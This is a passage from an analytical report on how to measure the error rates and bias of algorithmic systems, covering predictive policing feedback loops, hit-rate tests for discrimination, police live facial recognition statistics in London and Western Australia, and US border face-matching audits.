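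Another way to handle missing outcomes relies on good records. In their 2026 work on improving algorithms, Liu and colleagues get exact results under two assumptions. Among people with similar recorded characteristics, the decision must be unrelated to what they would have done, and everyone must have had some chance of release. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) similarly uses recorded characteristics to predict how a model will perform in a new population where nobody has observed outcomes.

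The first assumption fails if officials act on things they saw but did not write down. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tested this kind of failure using house prices, making homes above a price cutoff two, five or ten times as likely to enter the sample of homes with known prices. None of the six estimation methods tested remained valid.

The second assumption often fails as well. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova point out that New Hampshire may deny release to anyone arrested for murder, so data from released defendants cannot describe that group. They propose treating a decision as correct when nearly all officials would make it. They tried this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where it made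 little difference because staff rarely dismissed a call with near certainty. The method also assumes that officials are right when they nearly all agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that officials may instead share a misconception or a bias, in which case the method would build the bias into the measure of truth.

### Who appeals

Appeals reveal errors, but reviewers see only the decisions that users choose to appeal. Someone who lost an old holiday photo may not bother to appeal, while someone whose business depends on a page probably will. Some users don't know they can appeal, and others appeal every removal. In the next table, two invented platforms publish the same totals, and their reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

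| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 300 | 3,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals against rightful removals | 700 | 700 |
| Overturn rate, as a share of appeals | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| Share of all removals that were wrong | 3 percent | 30 percent |

Suppose Platform A's users appeal every wrongful removal, while Platform B's users appeal only one in ten. The 30 percent reversal rate on appeal reported by the European Commission is compatible with either pattern. Appeals against removals also provide no information about harmful posts that the platform left up.

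Reversals still give a minimum error rate. If reviewers were right to restore 300 posts and uphold 700 removals, between 3 and 93 percent of the 10,000 removals were wrong, because nobody examined the other 9,000. A sudden rise in reversals for one type of post can also be a useful warning if users' appeal habits and the reviewers' standards have not changed.

### Reviewers who have seen the answer

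A reviewer who knows what the system decided is not a fully independent check on whether it was right. In two experiments on legal judgements reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants gave their own verdict either before or after seeing an AI assessment. When the assessment was wrong, those who judged first gave verdicts closer to what the witness testimony supported. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a similar result for pathologists who used software to distinguish two types of liver cancer. They became more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

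An AI system can influence people's decisions even after they stop using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier experiment in which people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis. Those who worked with a biased AI went on repeating its errors after they stopped using it, even though people could do the task well unaided and the errors were easy to see. In the paper's new experiments, warning people about AI errors reduced this effect.

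When officers wrongly confirm a false alert, the published count includes it as a correct match. In the invented example, the camera raised 90 alerts, of which 10 were false. If officers wrongly confirmed five of the false alerts, the police would report precision of 94 percent instead of 89 percent. The risk is greatest when officers only compare the two photographs the software matched. Checking the person's name and documents gives them evidence that did not come from the software.

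But people do not always defer. Wisconsin judges rejected about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, and Liu, Raji and colleagues mention a trial in which employment caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions. A high rate of agreement could mean the system is accurate or reviewers are copying it. One way to tell the two apart is to have reviewers judge some cases before they see the system's answer.

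### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Records can determine where people look next, as well as which errors they can see. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, usually from police records. Officers who go to those places find crimes they would have missed if they had patrolled elsewhere, and these crimes enter the records used for the next forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol, a commercial system whose algorithm was public, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug use took place, built from census data and a national survey on drug use. The survey suggested that people of different races used drugs at similar rates. The software would nonetheless have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, exposing Black residents to targeted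 policing at about twice the rate of white residents. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers found 20 percent more crime wherever the software sent them. The software then rated crime as increasingly likely in the places it had already chosen.

PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair objection to treating the Oakland result as a measurement of PredPol's product. Lum and Isaac's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that its data included crime reports that led to no arrest, and were very similar to the type of data in PredPol's systems. According to The Markup (2021), a Los Angeles study by PredPol's founders found that arrest rates for people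 of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests that the software did not make arrests more unequal than analysts did, but both may have followed the same skewed records.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with a model of an urn. The urn holds one colour of ball for neighbourhood A and another for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour. Let *p* be the current share of balls for A, and let *a* and *b* be the chances of finding a crime on a patrol in each place. New balls then arrive, on average, in the ratio:

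A : B = *pa* : (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose crime is equally common in both places, but the urn starts with 80 balls for A and 20 for B. Police patrol A four days in five, find four-fifths of their crimes there, and so appear to confirm the forecast. Nothing moves the patrols back towards an even split. If A has even slightly more crime than B, nearly every patrol eventually goes to A. Experiments with the version of PredPol that Lum and Isaac had used showed the same runaway pattern.

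The remedy discounts crimes from places that police visit often. If the police add a ball for a crime in A only with probability 1 − *p*, and for a crime in B only with probability *p*, the ratio of new balls becomes:

*pa*(1 − *p*) : (1 − *p*)*bp* = *a* : *b*

The records now move towards the true ratio of crime. Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols, weaken the loop but do not remove it. This assumes that patrols discover crime without deterring it. If patrols prevent enough crime, records from A may fall and the loop may weaken, but the records would then understate how much crime A would have without patrols.

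### Hit rates as a test for bias

Officials and researchers often test for discrimination by comparing hit rates, the share of searches that find what police were looking for. If searches of Black drivers find drugs less often than searches of white drivers, police seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker grounds. The same reasoning applies when comparing the precision of a system's alerts between groups.

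The test can fail because a hit rate averages over everyone police searched, while discrimination depends on the weakest grounds police will accept for a search. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the next table, each driver has a 5, 20 or 80 percent chance of carrying drugs, and officers can tell which. Police search drivers in group A only when the chance is at least 20 percent.

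| | Searched at 5% | Searched at 20% | Searched at 80% | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 500 | 500 | 50 percent |
| Group B, same standard | 0 | 900 | 100 | 26 percent |
| Group B, lower standard | 400 | 0 | 600 | 50 percent |

In the second row, the hit rates differ widely even though police treat both groups alike. In the third, police search people in group B on grounds they would ignore in group A, and the hit rates are identical.

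Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by police departments in North Carolina. They used a "threshold test", which jointly estimates the spread of risk in each group and the standard that police apply to that group. They found that police applied lower standards when deciding whether to search Black and Hispanic drivers, and that comparing hit rates gave misleading results in some departments. Their method has to assume a mathematical form for the spread of risk, because it cannot be observed directly in the data.

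Defenders of hit rates can cite an economic argument from Knowles, Persico and Todd's *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001), which reasons that people who face a high chance of being searched will carry drugs less often. If drivers and police both adjust, everyone police search ends up about equally likely to carry drugs, so the average hit rate matches the rate among the people police were only just willing to search. This is plausible for professional smugglers who watch what police do, but much less so for a teenager with a little cannabis. It hardly applies to face recognition, since people on a watchlist cannot easily change how closely their faces match a photograph.

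An auditor can read a software system's threshold from its settings. If the threshold is the same for everyone, a difference in precision may only mean that one group has more people on the watchlist. Equal precision is also weak evidence of equal error rates, because a higher base rate in one group can offset a higher false positive rate.

### People who never enter the records

Police records usually begin when an officer stops someone, so they omit people whom officers saw but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this omission can hide discrimination even in how officers treat people after stopping them.

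Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians who behave identically. In each group, 100 people act in a seriously suspicious way, and officers stop all 100 and use force on 20. Officers also stop 100 Black pedestrians for trivial reasons and use force on five, but ignore white pedestrians who do the same things. In the records, police used force in 25 of 200 stops of Black pedestrians, or 12.5 percent, and in 20 of 100 stops of white pedestrians, or 20 percent. Police seem gentler with Black pedestrians because the trivial stops, which rarely led to force, doubled the number of stops in that group. Yet of the 1,000 pedestrians they saw in each group, police used force on 25 Black pedestrians and 20 white pedestrians.

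Knox and colleagues reanalysed records of police stops in New York City and found that the usual methods could severely understate racial bias in the use of force. They derived a correction and a range of possible values for the bias, but both depend on how many of the minority civilians police stopped would not have been stopped if they were white. Researchers cannot calculate that number from police records alone, so they need other evidence about whom officers see.

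Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) reply, in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, that researchers can still use the records to answer a narrower question. They can test whether officials treated people differently at a later stage, such as a prosecutor's decision to charge, if the records contain enough detail to compare similar cases. In the example, they would compare only the seriously suspicious pedestrians, find force in 20 percent of both groups, and rightly conclude that officers did not discriminate in using force once they had stopped such a person. The 100 needless stops would still be discriminatory, but a legislature that looked only at the use of force per stop would not find them.

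## Police reports on live facial recognition

London's police publish both the number of faces they scan and the number of alerts the system raises, so readers can calculate false alerts as a share of either number. Their report for September 2024 to September 2025 covers 203 deployments, in which the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces. The system raised 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false, and officers made 962 arrests.

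The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which announced the report, gives a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent. That is 10 false alerts among 3,147,436 faces scanned, or about one in 315,000. As a share of all alerts, the rate is 0.48 percent, or one in 208. Both rates are low, and ten people wrongly flagged in a year is a small number for a city of London's size.

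Police made an arrest after 46 percent of alerts. Big Brother Watch (2025), a group that campaigns against the cameras, objects that most people flagged "were not wanted for arrest". But many of the alerts that led to no arrest were probably correct, because the watchlist also includes missing people and offenders under court orders. If officers stop a registered sex offender and find that he is obeying his court order, the alert was correct and there is no reason to arrest him.

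Most of those arrested were wanted by the courts or the police. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports 549 wanted by the courts, 347 wanted by the force and 85 others. These figures add up to 981, which is 19 more than the total of 962, so the categories may overlap.

### Fewer false alerts, and fewer true ones

SW Londoner, a local news site, reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. The 2020 figure could come from as few as eight alerts, so a later starting point is more reliable. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court's judgment on a challenge to the cameras, reports about one false alert per 33,435 faces in the part of 2024 before 11 September. Over that period, 2.1 percent of alerts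 were false. The rate per face then fell by about 90 percent in the year the police report covers.

The force had raised its threshold in the meantime. It was 0.6 until June 2024, 0.62 for part of July and 0.64 from 25 July. The judges' two figures make it possible to work out what happened to true alerts as well:

alerts per face = false alerts per face / false alerts per alert = (1 / 33,435) / 0.021 ≈ 1 / 702

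That is about 142 alerts per 100,000 faces, of which 139 were true. In the year covered by the report, there were only 66 true alerts per 100,000 faces. At the higher threshold, the cameras may have missed some wanted people they would previously have flagged. The police may also have chosen places where fewer wanted people pass. Smaller watchlists don't seem to be the reason, since the lists held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names in 2023 and 2024 and averaged 15,537 between September 2024 and May 2025.

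The report's totals leave out how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. In an analysis the judges cite, a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission found that deployments correctly identified an average of 0.06 percent of their watchlists, or about nine people from a list of more than 15,000. Most of the others were presumably elsewhere in London that day, but some may have passed the cameras unrecognised.

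### What the 2026 record counts as true

The Metropolitan Police does not appear to have published an annual report for the following year, but its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists individual deployments from 6 January to 16 October 2026. The 295 rows add up to about 4.6 million faces, 2,878 alerts, 17 confirmed false alerts and 1,496 arrests. Confirmed false alerts were 0.0004 percent of faces and 0.59 percent of alerts, and arrests were 52 percent of alerts.

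The record does not define its column headings. The way the rows add up suggests these meanings:

- **True alert, confirmed:** officers established that the person was the one on the watchlist.
- **True alert, unconfirmed:** officers thought the match was right but did not establish who the person was, perhaps because they lost sight of them. In Thornton Heath on 12 March there were three alerts, one of them unconfirmed, but only two outcomes.
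- **Other outcome:** officers took some action short of an arrest. There were 312 of these.
- **No action:** officers took no further step, whether or not the alert was right. There were 1,050 of these. At King's Cross on 15 April the system raised seven true alerts and one false one, and the outcomes were seven arrests and one "no action", which must be the false alert.

The record's column for unconfirmed false alerts contains only zeros, while about 50 alerts are listed as true but unconfirmed. The force seems to have counted alerts as true when officers could not confirm them. If all 50 were false, the share of false alerts would be 2.3 percent, almost four times the published 0.59 percent. The true figure is probably much closer to 0.59 percent, since officers found nearly all the alerts they could check to be correct.

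Some rows contain mistakes. For Bromley on 29 September the force lists seven alerts and four arrests but no true or false alerts. For Uxbridge on 1 October it reports one false alert in 12,308 faces as a rate of 0.00008 percent, which is a hundred times too low. These mistakes barely affect the totals, but they suggest that nobody checked the rows before publication.

### Eight of ten false alerts

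Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the 2024–25 report were Black. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force said this was "based on a very small sample size" and any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large.

To test this, one needs to know what share of the people scanned were Black, strictly counting only those who were not on the watchlist. Call that share *s*. If the system wrongly flags everyone at the same rate, each false alert has probability *s* of concerning a Black person. The probability that at least eight of ten do is:

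*P* = 45*s*⁸(1 − *s*)² + 10*s*⁹(1 − *s*) + *s*¹⁰

The same share gives the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates:

ratio = (8 / *s*) / (2 / (1 − *s*)) = 4(1 − *s*) / *s*

| Black people's share of those scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten, if rates are equal | Observed false positive rate for Black people, compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 percent | 0.0004 percent | 26 times as high |
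| 30 percent | 0.16 percent | 9 times |
| 40 percent | 1.2 percent | 6 times |
| 50 percent | 5.5 percent | 4 times |
| 60 percent | 17 percent | 2.7 times |

The first row uses Black people's share of London's population in the 2021 census. Their share may be much higher in the crime hotspots where the police send the cameras. But the result is significant by the usual standard (a two-sided test at the 5 percent level) unless Black people made up at least 44 percent of those scanned. The force's statement is therefore right only if their share was that high or the force used a different comparison. The quoted passage does not include the comparison it used.

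The people who trigger false alerts could be compared with the people on the watchlist. A false alert requires someone on the list who looks like the passer-by. If many people on the list are Black, Black passers-by are more likely to resemble one of them, even if the software compares every pair of faces equally well. The watchlist would then be the cause of the racial disparity in false alerts, but the effect on the people stopped would be the same.

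Ten cases are also too few to rule out a serious problem. Suppose that 40 percent of the people scanned were Black, and that the system wrongly flagged them at twice the rate of everyone else. A year with ten false alerts would show a statistically significant disparity only about one time in eight. Big Brother Watch called it "disturbing" that 80 percent of those wrongly flagged were Black. That figure is accurate for the year, but as an estimate of the long-run share it has a 95 percent confidence interval of 44 to 97 percent.

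More years of data would help, but the 2026 record omits the ethnicity of the 17 people wrongly flagged. Laboratory tests can compare far more faces from each ethnic group, so they are better evidence about the software itself.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

The force says nobody was arrested because of a false alert during the year. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

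Shaun Thompson is a Black community worker who goes on street patrols to keep young people out of gangs. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson serious injury. Holgate and Farbey recount that officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. The officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. A copy of his passport photograph on his phone eventually confirmed his identity. SW Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes.

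Thompson's stop does not contradict the force's statement, because it happened in an earlier period and ended without an arrest. Since a false alert can lead to a stop without an arrest, a count of arrests is a poor measure of how false alerts affect people. In Western Australia, the police commissioner said none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest, but Bot Mutiny quotes him as adding that each one "did result in an interaction with that person". Officers there therefore questioned everyone the system wrongly flagged, compared with six out of ten in London.

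### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the force to court. In December 2024 Thompson withdrew the part of the claim about his own stop in return for a settlement payment, so the court never ruled on whether officers had treated him lawfully. The rest of the claim challenged the policy the force had adopted in September 2024, after the stop.

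Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with private life, free expression or assembly only in accordance with the law, and the rules must be public and clear enough to prevent officers from acting on a whim. Thompson and Carlo argued that the police's live facial recognition policy left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, rejected the claim on 21 April 2026. They pointed out that the policy allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and infrastructure, or when intelligence suggests that a particular person will be nearby. It also restricts who can go on a watchlist and requires a senior officer to approve each deployment in advance.

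The judges emphasised that the "merits and demerits" of the technology were not their concern. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, or that the force had breached its duty to consider equality. The judges also made no finding on whether the force reuses the same watchlist in different places, because the claimants had not prepared that argument properly. They refused to admit a professor's estimate of how much of London the policy would open to cameras, because a policy can cover a large area without being arbitrary. The professor's estimate was 62 to 85 percent, while the force's was 7.6 percent at most. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) calls the challenge narrow and says it left significant questions unanswered.

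In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, says the judgment shows that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning". The judges found that the policy contains real safeguards, but nobody in the case disputed the accuracy tests, so the judgment adds no independent evidence that the system is accurate.

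### Comparing three forces

The railway and Western Australian trials look better or worse than London depending on the denominator. British Transport Police, which covers Britain's railways, ran 18 deployments at London stations over six months, and Western Australia's police ran 100 over five months.

| | London, 2024–25 | London, 2026 | London railway stations | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
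| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | about 4.6 million | over 500,000 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,878 | 1 | 292 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 | 1 | 9 |
| False alerts per million faces | 3.2 | 3.7 | under 2 | 6.5 |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.48% | 0.59% | 100% | 3.08% |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,496 | 0 | 122 |
| Arrests per 100,000 faces | 31 | 33 | 0 | 9 |

The railway trial had the fewest false alerts, both in total and per face scanned, but it also had the highest share of alerts that were false, and it produced no arrests. Western Australia had the most false alerts per face scanned, and London had the lowest share of alerts that were false.

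The railway trial's low error rate per face is weak evidence of accuracy, because a single error in 500,000 faces is compatible with a true rate from 0.05 to 11 per million. Chance could also explain the difference in errors per face between London in 2024–25 and Western Australia. If the two systems had the same true rate, Western Australia would have a result at least this bad about one time in 11. The difference in errors per alert is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be due to the crowds, since London's cameras found about three times as many people on the watchlist per 100,000 faces.

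The lack of alerts at the stations is harder to explain. At the rate of London's other deployments, 500,000 faces would have set off about 330 alerts. Even at the rate of a quiet day at Leicester Square in August 2026, when 28,189 faces set off one alert, there would have been about 18. The railway police may have used a much shorter watchlist, a stricter threshold or cameras that captured faces poorly. Российская газета puts the cost of equipment and officers at £320,786, or about 64 pence per face. The railway police have since decided to try the cameras on the Underground, according to British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*. Another trial with no alerts would be uninformative unless the force also sent volunteers on the watchlist past the cameras.

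Police in Western Australia report 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. The total of 278 is close to the 283 alerts that police did not class as incorrect, so most of the arrests may have followed alerts. However, police have not said so, and one person could appear in more than one category.

Bill Rowlings, chief executive of Civil Liberties Australia, rejects the police's error rate of 0.00065 percent and proposes using convictions instead. If half of the 122 people arrested are not convicted, he says, the "incorrect" rate will be 50 percent. But a court may acquit someone the camera recognised correctly, so acquittals do not measure misidentification. They would help show whether the arrests were justified, which the police's rate does not address. The error rate per alert, 3.08 percent, is a stronger basis for his criticism.

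### The police case and the critics' case

The Metropolitan Police argue that the cameras find dangerous people who might otherwise have stayed at large, and that they save officers' time. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls. Between the start of 2024 and April 2026, the force made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology, and over 1,400 people were charged or cautioned. The force also cites individual cases. In Lewisham, an alert led officers to a registered sex offender who was hiding his browsing history in breach of a court order, and he was sentenced to 20 months in prison. At the Notting Hill Carnival, officers arrested a man wanted by the courts for nearly ten years for harassing a woman.

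That last arrest is good evidence that the cameras can find people whom ordinary policing has not found. The total of 962 is weaker evidence, because officers would have found some of the others anyway. Estimating how many would require comparing, for example, how quickly police find wanted people in areas with and without cameras.

The force also says that 85 percent of Londoners support the technology. According to the BBC, the survey asked about using it to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk to themselves. People who support those uses may still have doubts about others, such as its use at protests.

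Big Brother Watch calls the technology a "mass surveillance tool" that treats millions of innocent people like suspects. The group wants the police to stop using it until Parliament passes a law to govern it, according to SC Media. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, makes a similar case in the Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), saying that the force lacks clear legal authority and transparency and that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. The High Court's judgment two months later weakens her point about legal authority, since even Thompson and Carlo accepted that the force has the power to use the cameras. Parliament could still set stricter rules.

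Much of this dispute is about whether police should scan people they don't suspect of anything, rather than about accuracy. London's cameras scanned about 3,270 faces for each arrest, and a system with no false alerts would scan just as many. A lower error rate will therefore not reassure people who object to such scans, though those who consider a deleted scan harmless may accept 3,270 of them to arrest a wanted rapist.

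### Did the cameras cut crime in Croydon?

Police also claim that the cameras prevent crime. In 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026), Western Australia's commissioner, Col Blanch, says the benefits include community safety and visible deterrence as well as arrests. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police used cameras mounted on lamp posts and other street furniture at two places from October 2025 to March 2026. IET, the website of a professional body for engineers, reports the force's claim that the technology led to a 10.5 percent fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. Offences involving violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent.

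Comparing the same months avoids confusing the cameras' effect with the seasons, but crime may have fallen for other reasons. A better estimate would subtract the trend in similar places without the new cameras:

estimated effect = change in Croydon − change in similar town centres

If crime had fallen by 8 percent in the other centres, only 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall could be attributed to the cameras. This method still assumes that, without the cameras, crime in Croydon would have followed the same trend as in the other centres.

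The choice of site makes that assumption doubtful. The force's policy defines a crime hotspot as an area in the top quarter for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. Some areas reach the top quarter partly because of an unusually bad spell, and crime there tends to fall back whatever the police do, an effect called regression to the mean. The best comparison would therefore be with other hotspots that qualified at the same time but did not get fixed cameras.

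Officers also accompanied the cameras and made about 170 arrests during the pilot. Extra officers might have reduced crime without any cameras, and some crime may have moved to nearby streets. The technology may also have been in use during the earlier period. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* says that the force deployed it in all 32 London boroughs between September 2024 and September 2025. If some of those deployments took place in central Croydon during the comparison months, the pilot mainly compared fixed cameras with vans.

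Police reports that give percentage changes should also give the number of offences. A 21% fall from 100 offences to 79 could easily be chance, while the same percentage fall from 1,000 to 790 almost certainly would not be.

The deployment record lists 12 deployments from January to March 2026 at North End, the Croydon shopping street where the pilot took place. The cameras ran for about 51 hours in total, a little over 2 percent of the three months, and the deployments led to 89 arrests. The deployments could still have reduced crime if those arrests removed very active offenders, or if people avoided the street without knowing when the cameras were on. The force could test the second explanation by checking whether crime fell more on days when the cameras were running than on other days.

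## Border agencies' reports on face matching and traveller screening

A camera at a passport desk, unlike a street camera, triggers an alert when a face does not match, because nearly all travellers should match their own photographs.

American airports use two kinds of face matching, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (Gambler, 2022), which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, presented to a House subcommittee. One-to-many matching compares a live photograph with a gallery of everyone on the passenger list. One-to-one matching compares it with a single photograph, such as the one stored in the passport's chip. If an arriving traveller matches nobody in the gallery, the officer tries the passport photograph. If that fails too, the officer must send anyone aged 14 or over to secondary inspection, where other officers check identity more thoroughly.

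Raising the threshold therefore makes a border camera fail to match honest travellers more often and accept impostors less often, the opposite of its effect on the street.

The size of the gallery matters as well. If an impostor has a chance *q* of matching any one photograph by accident, the chance of matching at least one of *N* is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

If *q*, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in 100,000, an impostor's chance of falsely matching at least one photo is 0.3 percent in a gallery of 300 passengers and 9.5 percent in a gallery of 10,000. This is a good reason to keep galleries small. But even a small gallery will usually include the passport's real owner, and an impostor has good reason to borrow a passport from someone who looks like him.

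### 39 impostors among 51 million travellers

The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit of the airport system, *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), covers arrivals from May 2019 to September 2021 and uses figures from U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

| | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers processed with face matching | 51.1 million | |
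| Travellers aged 14 and over sent to secondary inspection after a mismatch | about 23,000 | 1 in 2,200 travellers |
| Impostors identified | 39 | 1 in 590 referrals, or 1 in 1.3 million travellers |

Only 0.17 percent of referrals exposed an impostor, whereas more than 99 percent of London's alerts were correct. This does not necessarily make the border system worse, because impostors may be far rarer at passport desks than wanted people are on London's streets. Whether finding one impostor justifies 590 inspections depends largely on how long the inspections take and how officers treat the travellers.

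An impostor in these figures is someone who used another person's identity, whether or not they had a right to enter. Of the 39 impostors, officers admitted 15 as US citizens and two with orders to appear before an immigration judge. The other 22 did not get in. Six of the 39 had criminal records, and prosecutors initially accepted three cases.

The earliest impostor case on the list is from 26 September 2020, so the list has none from the first 16 months of the audit period. It has one from the American fiscal year 2020, which ended four days after that case. CBP used face matching on more than 23 million travellers in that fiscal year, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Says Biometric Processing Up in FY ’20 Despite Downturn in Travel*. That total covers arrivals, departures and preclearance, in which American officers inspect passengers at a foreign airport before they fly.

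The timing is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if nine-tenths of the 51.1 million travellers had arrived after 25 September 2020, the probability of all 39 cases falling in that period would be under 2 percent, assuming the cases were independent. CBP probably changed how it looked for or recorded impostors.

### Why the count might be so low

A count of impostors caught, like a count of police alerts, depends on both the base rate and recall. An impostor is caught only if the software fails to match the face and officers then work out why. If the system caught 90 percent of impostors, about 43 came to American airports and four got past. If it caught 5 percent, about 780 came and 741 got past. We cannot tell from the audit which case is closer to the truth. DHS OIG acknowledges that its analysis leaves out people with fraudulent documents whom the software matched, as well as mismatched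 travellers whom officers wrongly cleared.

A low count of detected impostors could mean that few try to fly to the United States, perhaps because airlines check passports before boarding. It could also mean that the cameras deter impostors, in which case the count understates the system's value. Or the system could be missing most of the impostors who do try.

If the cameras deterred impostors, detections should jump when they are installed and then fall as word spreads. At airports, detections instead rose from none at first to 39 in the last year. More impostors were caught at the land border. Gilmer's *Facial Scans Catch ‘Impostors’ at Border as Agencies Embrace Use* cites a CBP official's figure of more than 1,000 impostors since 2018, the "vast majority" of them on the Mexican border during the previous year, as CBP introduced the technology at pedestrian crossings. This suggests that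 impostors had been walking past officers unnoticed, and supports CBP's claim that software detects them better than people do. The land border figure also makes it more plausible that impostors really are rarer at airports, though the two places do not use identical procedures.

To test for deterrence, researchers could compare airports that received cameras at different times and check whether impostors moved to airports or crossings without cameras. Covert tests measure misses more directly. An agency sends people through passport control with other people's documents and estimates recall from the share who are caught.

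Between November 2018 and August 2019, CBP's own testing division used testers posing as impostors to check whether officers would identify them. According to DHS OIG, officers mostly followed procedure but "did not always identify the testers". The audit gives neither the number of testers nor the share caught, so readers cannot use the result to estimate how many real impostors got through.

CBP responded by requiring officers to try the passport photograph whenever the gallery search failed, and to get a supervisor's approval before releasing a mismatched traveller. It later stopped officers from overriding a mismatch for anyone aged 14 or over. The written guidance dates from April 2019, so it does not easily explain why detections began in September 2020. The ban on overrides might explain it, but the audit describes the ban only as recent. Either way, the covert tests were run under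 an older procedure, and only new tests would show whether the changes worked.

A good test would use many testers who resemble the passports' owners, since real impostors presumably do. With only 50 testers, officers could catch every one and still have a true miss rate of almost 6 percent.

Random checks would be less useful here than covert tests. The Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), the rule under which CBP photographs foreign travellers, notes that every inspection booth at entry has a fingerprint reader. Officers could therefore take fingerprints from a random sample of matched travellers whose prints are already on file. But if one matched traveller in a million is an impostor, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of including no impostors.

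### What a 97 percent match rate measures

CBP reported a match rate above 97 percent for fiscal 2020. The match rate is the share of photographed travellers whose faces the software matched. Nearly all travellers are honest, so the rate mainly measures how often the software recognises honest people.

Suppose a million travellers include ten impostors. The match rate would be only 0.001 percentage points higher if the software accepted all ten than if it rejected them all. Software that accepted every face would have a match rate of 100 percent and never catch an impostor.

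Identity Week's *CBP doubles down on seamless global entry* (2025) reports that the rate has since passed 99 percent, "ensuring absolute accuracy". Better software, better cameras or more recent photographs could explain the rise. But CBP could also have raised the rate by lowering the threshold, which would let more impostors through. To rule that out, legislators would need the threshold for each year and the share of impostors the software accepted in tests at that threshold.

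Most travellers who fail to match do not go to secondary inspection. If 2 to 3 percent of the 51.1 million airport arrivals had failed the gallery search, between 1 million and 1.5 million people would have failed, but officers referred only about 23,000. Officers presumably cleared most of the others by matching the passport photograph or examining the document. One-to-one matching also sometimes fails for ordinary reasons, such as a damaged passport chip or a member of the military travelling on a state identity card and government orders, which have no chip.

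The 23,000 referrals exclude children under 14, for whom officers could override a mismatch at their discretion. The figures therefore show little about adults who bring in a child on another child's passport, although the department says it photographs travellers of all ages partly to combat child trafficking.

Defense Daily quotes a CBP official as saying the agency was not seeing "demographic-based" issues among the 2 to 3 percent. Biometric Update's *CBP built out more face biometrics capabilities during COVID doldrums of 2020* reports a similar assurance from the department, which did not publish specific numbers. According to Gambler, CBP has data on travellers' age, gender and nationality, but not their race or ethnicity. CBP therefore cannot use its travel records to compare match rates by race.

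The overall match rate could easily hide a difference between groups. If a group makes up a tenth of travellers, and the software fails to match 6 percent of them and 2.7 percent of everyone else, the overall match rate is 97 percent. Members of that group would face extra checks more than twice as often as other travellers.

### Travellers the cameras did not photograph

A match rate also leaves out anyone whose photograph the cameras did not take. CBP had an independent team within the agency test face matching at departure gates in May and June 2019. Gambler reports three results:

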